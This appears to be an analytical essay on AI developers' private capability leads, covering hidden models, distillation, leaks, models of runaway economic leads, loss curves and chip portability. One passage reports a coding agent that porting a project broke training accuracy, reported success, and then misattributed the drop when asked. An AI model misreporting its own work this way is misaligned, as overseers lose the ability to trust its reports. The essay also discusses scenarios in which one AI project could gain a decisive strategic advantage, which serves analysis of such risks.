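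Accidents have also revealed hidden models, because a firm can't control who finds out about a secret model once it acts on other people's computers. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How many months

Some gap always exists, because a developer needs time to test a model, train it to behave and prepare to serve it to customers. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imply a delay of between two and nine months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which of two versions he meant. These delays do not directly measure a gap in capability, because the work done during them is part of what makes the released model good.

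Model 2 allows a better estimate, because Anthropic published its test results alongside those of its restricted models. The main scores appear in *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, and *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The index in the table is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research test consists of real tasks from Anthropic's research and development.

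| | Capability index | Research tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's human researchers | – | 85% |

Model 2 was 1.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi converts into about a month of progress. Other reasonable conversions give similar results. In Epoch's open-weight comparison, 8 points corresponded to four months, or 2 points a month, which would make the gap about three weeks. Anthropic's models gained 2.38 points between April and mid-July at the latest, and at that slower pace 1.5 points would take about two months.

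On research tasks Model 2 did much better, beating Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points. That gap can't sensibly be converted into months of progress, because Mythos 5 had scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, which leaves no upward trend to extrapolate. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, since Anthropic may not have given an internal research tool all the general skills that the index rewards. If so, a hidden model could be only slightly ahead overall but well ahead at the work that matters most to its owner.

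Anthropic said that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That earlier jump was large, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined cyber tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the previous trend predicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was two to three months ahead of the trend. In April 2026, then, the participants in Project Glasswing had a tool about four months ahead of the best model OpenAI was selling. Epoch AI also found that a weaker early version of Mythos Preview was in circulation under the same name, which helps explain why some people thought the model was overrated.

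These estimates run from a few weeks to several months and are for different models, skills and dates. None covers the models Mills's sources described in November. The August report covered models up to 15 July, four months earlier. It is quite possible that the hidden gap was a month in July and much larger by the time of the Riemann proof.

The estimates also measure the gap between hidden models and models that some customers could already use, whereas a private lead is a gap between firms. If one firm's internal model is six months ahead of anything on sale and its rival's is five months ahead, the first firm leads by only one month. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison, and the companies may not be able to either, since each can test only its own hidden models.

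A fixed release delay also hides a larger gap when progress is faster. If the index rises by 1.5 points a month, a firm that waits three months to release its best model is 4.5 points ahead of its own public products. At 4 points a month, the same delay hides a 12-point gap.

### How a lead gets out

Every announcement reveals something to rivals. Rivals who see a system card with record scores learn that a certain level of ability is possible, and roughly which skills improved. That alone can save them money, because a research programme is much less risky when it is known to have worked somewhere. A published proof shows them that long, expensive reasoning on hard problems is worth paying for. Companies that need customers, investors and recruits can hardly avoid giving such hints.

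Competitors often rediscover what a firm keeps secret. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1-preview model, but within months DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores, and DeepSeek published a description of the reinforcement learning it used to train R1. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have caught up partly by copying, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

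Such copying is called distillation. The copier sends a large number of questions or tasks to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains part of the first one's ability without the copier having to work out how to create it. It improves most on the kinds of task in the collection, so a copier who asks only about programming gets a model that is better at programming but improves little at other tasks.

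rud.is gives the two conditions under which Anthropic counts a distillation attack as a success. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and the resulting model must show a real improvement in coding, cyber offence or biology. To test its defences, Anthropic took the attacker's side and trained base models (models that have had only pre-training) on transcripts from its live service. With the defences in place, the copies gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get round them.

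Ten thousand transcripts is a small number for a company with millions of users. A firm that sells a model widely must therefore expect some distillation, and can mainly hope to make it slower, more expensive and less complete. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, so the firm could stop this leak entirely by selling no access to its models, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

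Departing staff take methods and judgement with them, including know-how that nobody has written down.

Intruders are a more varied threat, because what they can do depends on which systems they reach. Someone might get into a firm's business systems, which hold things like salary records, customers' contact details and internal messages, without reaching the model weights.

A competitor with that data could poach staff or approach customers, but could not run the firm's models. The internal messages might be worth more than the rest if researchers discuss in them what has worked, but the competitor would still have to rebuild the method and pay for the training. With the weights, it could skip both and run the model as soon as it had the chips. As with the Llama leak, however, it still could not make the next model.

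An incident in April 2026 fell between these two cases. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained an access key. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was then off limits to the public. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. As rud.is recounts, the contractors never got the weights, but they could question the model and keep its answers. If no usage limit applied, a simple program could have collected 10,000 transcripts in those two weeks, or about 700 a day, but there is no sign that the contractors tried this.

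Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make theft of the weights more attractive, as easier ways to get at the model close. It also expects its exposure to grow as it rents compute from more providers, some with weaker security than others. Firms that need the most compute to stay ahead may therefore have more places to defend than their rivals.

How long a firm can preserve a lead by restricting access to a model depends on rivals' fastest way to catch up. A blogger at rud.is believes that the open-weight GLM-5.3 already matches Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity. That probably overstates GLM-5.3's ability, since Epoch found that the best open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills. Even by Epoch's figures, though, a firm that limits a model to vetted customers has well under a year before a similar one is freely available.

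### Safety or advantage

A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous or because it is valuable. In both cases, outsiders see a model they cannot use and a statement from its owner. The two motives also tend to strengthen together, because the ability to break into most networks or speed up AI research makes a model both more dangerous and more valuable.

Model 2 shows how little outsiders can infer from a firm's decision not to release a model. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. A machine-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), instead says that Anthropic is holding the model back over concerns about misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and cybersecurity. thezvi thinks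 Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors if released. Anthropic's explanation fits the modest index score best, and the summary seems to have added a motive the company never gave. But all of these explanations are consistent with the model not being for sale.

A firm's own use of a model before release is better evidence of why it is holding the model back. If it fears what the model might do, it would probably limit use by its own staff as well. Heavy internal use suggests either that the firm considers the danger manageable in its own hands or that danger was not the main reason for the delay. In August, when OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, an analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic will most likely reach human-level general AI first if other companies hold back and Anthropic does not pause internally.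 Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but the firm keeps most of its technical lead. Rules requiring firms to disclose their internal models would at least let outsiders see how the firms use them.

The scope and length of a restriction can also indicate why a firm imposed it. OpenAI slowed Astra's release after finding potentially critical cyber risks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that the model had shown signs of misalignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within weeks OpenAI was preparing a broad release, with limits on the abilities it had identified as dangerous. Anthropic similarly replaced a general hold on Mythos Preview with safeguards on particular topics. A firm trying mainly to keep rivals from a better model would have little reason to sell them nearly all of it. Both firms were also approaching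 share offerings and wanted to reassure investors about growth and governments about risk, so releasing the models with limits suited them commercially too.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions sceptics who suspect a simpler commercial motive. They see Anthropic's emphasis on danger as a way to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. One restriction the article describes is especially hard to interpret. Fable 5 limits requests about building highly capable AI, as well as requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic quickly revised the rule, so that the model now either refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases. People who worry about runaway AI research have good reason to want this limit, but it also restricts the customers most likely to be Anthropic's competitors,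 while Anthropic's own researchers still use its strongest models for the same work.

It is also hard to tell whether a firm defends against distillation for safety or to protect its lead. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so foreign governments could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. This argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally if Anthropic had no competitors. But a company that cared only about its lead would install the same defences and could publish the same argument.

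Actions that slow a firm's own progress are better evidence that it cares about safety, because they reduce its lead. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. The delay gave rivals time to catch up, though the extra security presumably makes it harder for them to steal the model.

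## Whether a lead grows or shrinks over time

The third premise is that a private lead lasts or grows. A lead can be measured in two ways, which can move in opposite directions. The clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at a given moment. A 2019 argument that a lead of a few months might be enough to take over the world confused these two measures, as its author soon realized.

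### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if progress is continuous. A common view is that none could, because many projects would share in the progress by trading with each other and stealing each other's techniques. Even under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

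Kokotajlo's evidence comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered its contemporaries. No country ever had that lead, because several great powers always stayed close together. But if progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years of it fit into three years. At 100 times faster, they fit into just under four months.

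Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show that a project could get that far ahead without finding more ideas than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project finds ideas, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose ten projects find ten ideas a year each. Nine publish everything and one publishes nothing. After a year the hoarder can use all 100 ideas and the others only 90, although it found no more than any of them did. The difference grows by ten every year for as long as the hoard stays secret.

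Ideas get out through leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo sees no reason for this spread to speed up 10 or 100 times along with research, since the people and institutions involved stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. A shortage of money would not force a project to sell its ideas early either, because investors already tolerate years of losses at AI companies.

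The history is guesswork, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. The comparison also fits a company less well, because Germany's advantage over the world of 1910 consisted of aircraft, tanks and trained crews that already existed. A firm three years ahead in AI might have better designs for such things, but someone would still have to build them. Copying has also become easier since 2019, because a rival can distill part of a model's ability from answers it buys.

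### Ninety ideas ahead

Kokotajlo found a mistake in the step about keeping a lead for several years. He had measured leads in hoarded ideas in one part of the argument and in years in another.

Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the follower has 10. If the field finds 30 ideas a year, and the follower gains ideas at that pace, it needs three years to have as many as the leader has now. If the field finds 300 a year, it needs about four months. The leader is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths. To stay three years ahead, it would need a lead of 900 ideas.

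Having more ideas helps a leader find new ones faster, but this doesn't necessarily lengthen its lead in time. Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret, and each project's stock of ideas doubles every year. A leader with 200 ideas is one year ahead of a follower with 100. Two years later they have 800 and 400. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower is still one year behind because it goes through the same growth a year later. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind the first.

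Using AI to speed up AI research does not by itself lengthen the leader's lead in months, provided the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the same point. To extend that lead, the leader needs something the follower will still lack when it gets there, such as more chips.

The leader does worse when much of its progress comes from public work, because the follower gets that work too. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public sources. The table below applies this example to the same 90-idea lead, assuming that research becomes ten times faster and that the follower finds two-thirds as many private ideas as the leader. The last column shows the result if only half of the leader's new ideas are public.

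| | Before the speed-up | After a year, 90% public | After a year, 50% public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new ideas per year | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Follower's new ideas per year | 30 | 290 | 250 |
| Ideas ahead | 90 | 100 | 140 |
| Clock-time lead | 3 years | 4 months | 7 months |

In both cases the lead grows when measured in ideas but shrinks when measured in time. At these rates, the leader would need 78 years to rebuild a three-year lead if 90% of its ideas were public, and 13 years if half were.

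Nobody knows what share of progress comes from public knowledge, but in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much progress public knowledge alone could produce. They trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, doubling every 13 months. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) uses an estimate that AI software as a whole has recently doubled in efficiency every six months. On those figures, public work would account for nearly half of progress rather than 90%. The comparison is very rough, since Patel and Han tested only pre-training, on a small scale and with fairly easy questions.

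Counting ideas also treats each one as equally useful to everybody. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his made-up example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with little compute would gain little from learning such a technique, so a leak narrows the gap less than the toy model implies.

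Kokotajlo stands by the rest of his argument. He still thinks a company doing around 30% of the important research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead.

### Time against capability

Some people argue instead that faster progress makes a short lead more valuable. If progress becomes ten times faster and a firm stays three months ahead of its rival, the capability gap between them becomes ten times larger.

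Kokotajlo's original essay makes a similar argument. In his scenario the leader's advantage narrows to six months, but by then six months equals 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That estimate is too high. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and much of that range falls short of the 30 years he thinks a conqueror would need.

The two arguments are compatible because they use the same equation but hold different parts of it fixed. If progress is steady, the capability gap equals the pace of progress multiplied by the leader's lead in time. A fixed stock of secrets gives the leader a fixed capability gap, so faster progress shortens the lead. But if the follower copies everything three months late, the lead is fixed and faster progress widens the gap.

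Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether leaks speed up along with research. Suppose a firm finds 30 private ideas a year and each leaks after a year. At any time, it then has about 30 ideas that its rivals lack. If it starts finding 300 a year and leaks still take a year, that number grows to 300 and the firm stays a year ahead. If ideas also leak ten times faster, the number stays at 30 and the lead shrinks to about five weeks. Staff probably won't change jobs ten times as often, which favours the leader, but rivals' AI systems may well rediscover ideas ten times as fast.

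A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and he answered that it might. That seems right for a contest that takes place at one moment, such as a bid for a contract or an attack on a computer network, because the better system wins even if the loser will have an equally good one a few months later.

Lasting dominance also takes time, because the leader has to use its advantage to get things that rivals can't quickly copy. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A firm four months ahead couldn't finish either before its rivals had similar AI, unless the AI made building much faster. It could still do well by staying four months ahead indefinitely, since it would always have the best product. But customers who can wait four months for a cheaper equivalent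 limit what it can charge. And if progress levels off, the follower catches up four months later.

### RAND's model of runaway leads

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma worked out when such a gap would keep growing by itself. He calls this a decisive economic advantage, where economic feedback keeps widening the leader's lead until the follower cannot contest it. The term covers only resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn them into political or military power.

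His model has two economies, and it tracks four gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap: how good each side's AI is
- z, the deployment gap: how much work each side gives its AI to do
- h, the hardware gap: how much AI each side's chips and data centres can run
- k, the capital gap: how much each side has of other productive assets, such as machines and buildings

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap, y, combines them:

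y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

If the leader's technology becomes twice as good and nothing else changes, y is 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.48, so its income is about 1.6 times the follower's. Investors then put more capital into the more productive economy. Once k has caught up, y reaches 0.69 and the leader's income is twice the follower's.

The leader begins with a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. After it fades, the gaps drive each other:

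- yearly change in x = λx·x + β × (the smaller of z and h)
- yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)
- yearly change in h = μ·y + λh·h

λx (lambda-x) is the effect of a technology gap on its own growth. If it is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in five years. If it is positive, better AI helps its owner improve it further, so the gap widens on its own. β is how much the leader learns from using AI, ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use, and μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware. λz and λh are always negative, so the deployment and hardware gaps would each shrink if nothing else widened them. τ is how much deployment slows when there are too few chips to run the AI.

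Sytsma divides the possibilities into four cases, although a simulated economy can move from one to another.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment may feed each other | Income may buy enough hardware to lift the limit |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition for a runaway lead, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce each other with delays |

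When there is enough hardware, a lead fades if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

The first condition means that the forces closing the gaps must together be stronger than those widening them. The second means that the two catch-up rates must outweigh the loop in which use improves technology and better technology leads to more use. If that loop is strong enough, a lead can keep growing even when λx and λz are both negative. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

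When hardware is the limit and capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for the lead to fade becomes λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the catch-up side is 0.0225 and the feedback side is 0.08, so the lead keeps growing. With hardware as the limit, the figures are 0.015 and 0.01, so the lead fades. The chip shortage has this effect because it stops the leader from deploying its better AI widely enough to learn from it.

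A hardware shortage does not always help the follower. In another scenario the λ values are −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9, and μ is 0.1. Even when hardware is the limit, the catch-up side is only 0.02, against 0.09 on the other side. The leader's higher income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can, so the shortage, which slowed the leader at first, now keeps the follower from catching up.

### What the simulations found

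Nobody has good estimates for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. He did 500 runs for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run covered 20 years and drew every uncertain value independently and uniformly from a wide range, such as 0 to 1 for β and ρ.

The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome. "Extreme" means the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

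| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, not extreme | Lead grows, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

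Whether the lead grows depends on the feedback and hardly at all on the length of the head start. A longer head start makes the lead become extreme sooner, because the feedback acts on a larger initial lead. In the runs where the lead grew without becoming extreme, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

Most of the runaway leads follow directly from the range Sytsma chose for λx, which was −0.30 to 0.50. Because of that range, 62.5% of the draws were positive. A positive λx always breaks the condition for the lead to fade, because multiplying it by the negative λz gives a negative number, which cannot exceed β × ρ. The results therefore don't show that a lead in AI has a four in five chance of running away.

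Of the remaining runs, about 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and the lead faded in roughly 840 (56%) of those. Only 82 of the 2,024 runs with an extreme outcome lacked a positive λx. Without self-reinforcing technology, leads still grew fairly often but became extreme in only about one run in twenty. Hardware bought with the leader's extra income drove 80 of those 82 cases, and the development flywheel drove the other two.

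The upper limit of 0.50 for λx rests on several guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed never spreads to the follower. Kokotajlo's retraction makes the last assumption doubtful. If the follower automates its own research six months after the leader does, it gets the same speed-up, and the leader's advantage may stay fixed at six months.

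When λx is positive, the follower can still stay the same amount of time behind. If two identical projects are six months apart and their growth rates rise as their AI improves, the leader's AI becomes twice as good as the follower's, then four times as good, and so on, while the follower stays six months behind. Sytsma's model would count that as a runaway lead.

Sytsma points out that another of the model's simplifications, constant catch-up rates, favours the leader. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and may close the gap faster. If so, some of the runaway leads would level off at a large but finite size.

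He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures, such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, prevented the extreme outcome in about 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

### Two firms instead of two economies

Sytsma models the leader and follower as whole economies and assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits output. He finds that a runaway lead can still occur when the assumption about labour is relaxed. Replacing the economies with firms changes more than relaxing that assumption does.

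An economy keeps most of the extra output its AI produces, but a developer keeps only what its customers pay. If a model saves a bank $10 million a year and competition holds the price to $1 million, the bank keeps nine-tenths of the gain. The link from better technology to more hardware is therefore weaker for a firm, and that link caused nearly all the extreme outcomes that occurred without self-reinforcing technology. A follower can also fund its spending from sources other than its own AI income. Google and Meta can pay for chips from advertising, and a start-up can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up.

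Techniques probably also spread faster between firms than between two hostile blocs, because rival developers hire each other's staff, rent from the same cloud companies and can buy each other's products. This should make λx more negative.

On the other hand, a firm can take hardware directly from a rival, as Anthropic did when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, whereas in Sytsma's equations the leader's purchases never reduce what the follower has. A firm can also go bankrupt or sell itself to the leader, which a country can't do. So firms that fall behind may drop out well before their income falls to a hundredth of the leader's.

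Keeping a lead private changes β most. A firm that hides its best model learns about it only from its own staff's use. Without customer feedback, the deployment loop has little to improve the model with, and the model earns money only indirectly. Unless the firm can profit from using the model itself, a private lead in this framework grows only if λx is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the firm's own research in a way its rivals do not match.

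### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, provided new evidence on the pace of progress in November 2026 by publishing the company's record of pre-training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is equal to log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

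*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the results and finds a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity, measured in natural logarithms, fell by 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

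A rival whose loss was 0.022 higher than OpenAI's was a year behind at the old pace, but would be only about seven weeks behind at the new pace if it could match it. For a rival that stays three months behind, the gap in loss is now seven times as large as before.

Whether the faster pace will last is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary causes explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the pre-training problem also let the company use compute that it had not been able to put to good use before. On this account, the faster pace comes mostly from clearing a backlog, and it should slow once the backlog is gone.

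Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the record shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. That fits gw's account, and it also makes the factor of seven look more dramatic, since almost any improvement is large next to a nearly flat line. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI itself says the sample of unseen code is small.

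Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models better. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, a measure of loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. A firm could therefore have a large private lead in post-training that its loss curve would not show.

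No one can yet use loss to tell which firm is ahead. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered Pachocki by publishing his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time in both curves. But developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, as they write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They also warn that a limit on loss alone would let firms accumulate better training methods without using them. Those methods could leak to rivals, or let a firm that broke the limit move ahead very quickly.

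Capability scores allow comparisons between firms. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's page of short posts that has been added to since that year, breaks the index down by company. According to that breakdown, the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and it took the company past its rivals. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and took the lead.

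nostalgebraist suspects that both firms went through the same change, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart. Other people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. The difference matters for λx. A method that every firm eventually adopts gives the first one a temporary gap, whereas AI that does research could keep widening it.

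Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees some evidence for the research explanation. He estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, without being held back by a shortage of compute for experiments. He thinks such a shortage is quite possible later, and that a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Even a runaway acceleration would help one firm pull away only if the others did not accelerate too. So far each firm's pace has roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's doubled while it was behind.

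## Hardware built for one platform, and the precedent of IBM

The fourth premise is that rivals cannot follow the leader because they lack the hardware or the people. Rivals could struggle to follow if chips are scarce, or if the leader's models are closely fitted to one kind of chip that rivals cannot get or use well. In the 1960s, IBM used software to tie customers to its machines, and it dominated computing for about 25 years.

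### What ties software to a chip

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. Any AI chip can do that, but each design needs its own instructions for cutting up the grids, moving the pieces between memory and processor, and combining the results. A small program that does this for one operation is called a kernel. A poorly written kernel can give the right answer but leave the chip idle most of the time.

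Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs), and since 2007 it has offered CUDA, a programming system for using them on work other than graphics. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning CUDA kernels. Most AI researchers never work with these directly. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls the kernels for them. But their code still tends to assume an Nvidia chip in dozens of small ways.

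Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips trade some of a GPU's flexibility for cheaper AI arithmetic. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rates Nvidia's software as very mature and the software for TPUs and Trainium as moderately mature. It lists the main drawbacks of TPUs and Trainium as inflexibility and lock-in, and those of GPUs as cost, power use and limited memory bandwidth.

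AI developers are designing chips too. Meta has MTIA, and OpenAI is working with the chip company Broadcom on Titan, which is meant for running models rather than training them. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* suggests that OpenAI wants Titan partly to put pressure on its existing suppliers. If Nvidia cuts its prices in response, a chip can pay for itself without ever running a model.

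### What moving to another chip takes

Any chip with enough memory can hold a model's weights, so moving a model to a different kind of chip means adapting the code around the weights. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) measured how much of that work an AI agent can now do. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten published research projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU.

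Eight of the ten projects kept their original result, or at least matched what the old code did on the GPU. The agent's median cost was $9.74, and its median time was just under two hours. Of its 70 attempts, 53 failed, nearly half of them without any error message. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project.

When the agent spread one project's training over four TPU chips, it made an error that would be easy to miss. Training programs usually cap the size of each adjustment to the weights so that a few odd examples can't throw the model off course. The GPU version computed each adjustment from 32 examples and then capped it. In the four-chip version, each chip capped an adjustment computed from its own eight examples, and the program then averaged the results. Accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%, below that of the older method the project was meant to beat. The agent reported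 success. When the researchers asked about the lower accuracy, it attributed the drop to the TPU's number format, which the single-chip version had used without trouble.

Frontier developers train on many thousands of chips, so such a mistake could go unnoticed in far more places, and it could spoil a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars instead of a few. Sun and colleagues also chose only projects with no expected obstacles, each small enough to fit on one chip. Their results probably make the move look easier than it is at the frontier.

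The software matters about as much as the chip. In another test, the researchers ran the same experiment on the same TPU with two programs connecting it to PyTorch. The older program kept the chip busy 11% of the time, and the newer one, TorchTPU, 88%. With TorchTPU, the run took about half as long as on the GPU and cost 25% less. In the main study, the TPU was cheaper for five of the nine projects that finished and more expensive for four.

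*Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) explains that Google and Meta released TorchTPU as free, open-source software in October 2026. *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon opened a public test of a similar program for Trainium at the same time. It adds that some models still need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from a TPU. Google and Amazon, two of the largest chip designers, are therefore paying for software that makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, but also to leave Google and Amazon.

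AI agents do much worse on chips they know little about. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), one kernel-writing system scored 87% on Nvidia chips and 25% on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, on the same 110 operations. Trainium is also hard for agents because its design is unusual, with several processing engines working side by side. *NKI-Agent* (2026) describes this design and trains a model specifically on 6,000 Trainium tasks. Meta's MTIA barely appears in public training data, so Meta gives its own agent a library of internal notes on the chip, as *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes. Even a competitor that obtained MTIA chips would have to work out much of this information for itself.

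Frontier developers can afford to support several kinds of chip. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it runs on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Its own software layer assigns each job to a chip, and took "years of significant investment to build", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Suppose, for illustration, that supporting a second kind of chip costs $300 million a year and makes half of a firm's computing 10% cheaper. A firm that spends $40 billion a year on compute would save $2 billion, while one that spends $100 million would save only $5 million, far less than the cost of support, and would stay with Nvidia. Porting costs therefore hold back small developers more than they give one large developer an advantage over another.

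### What designing model and chip together gains

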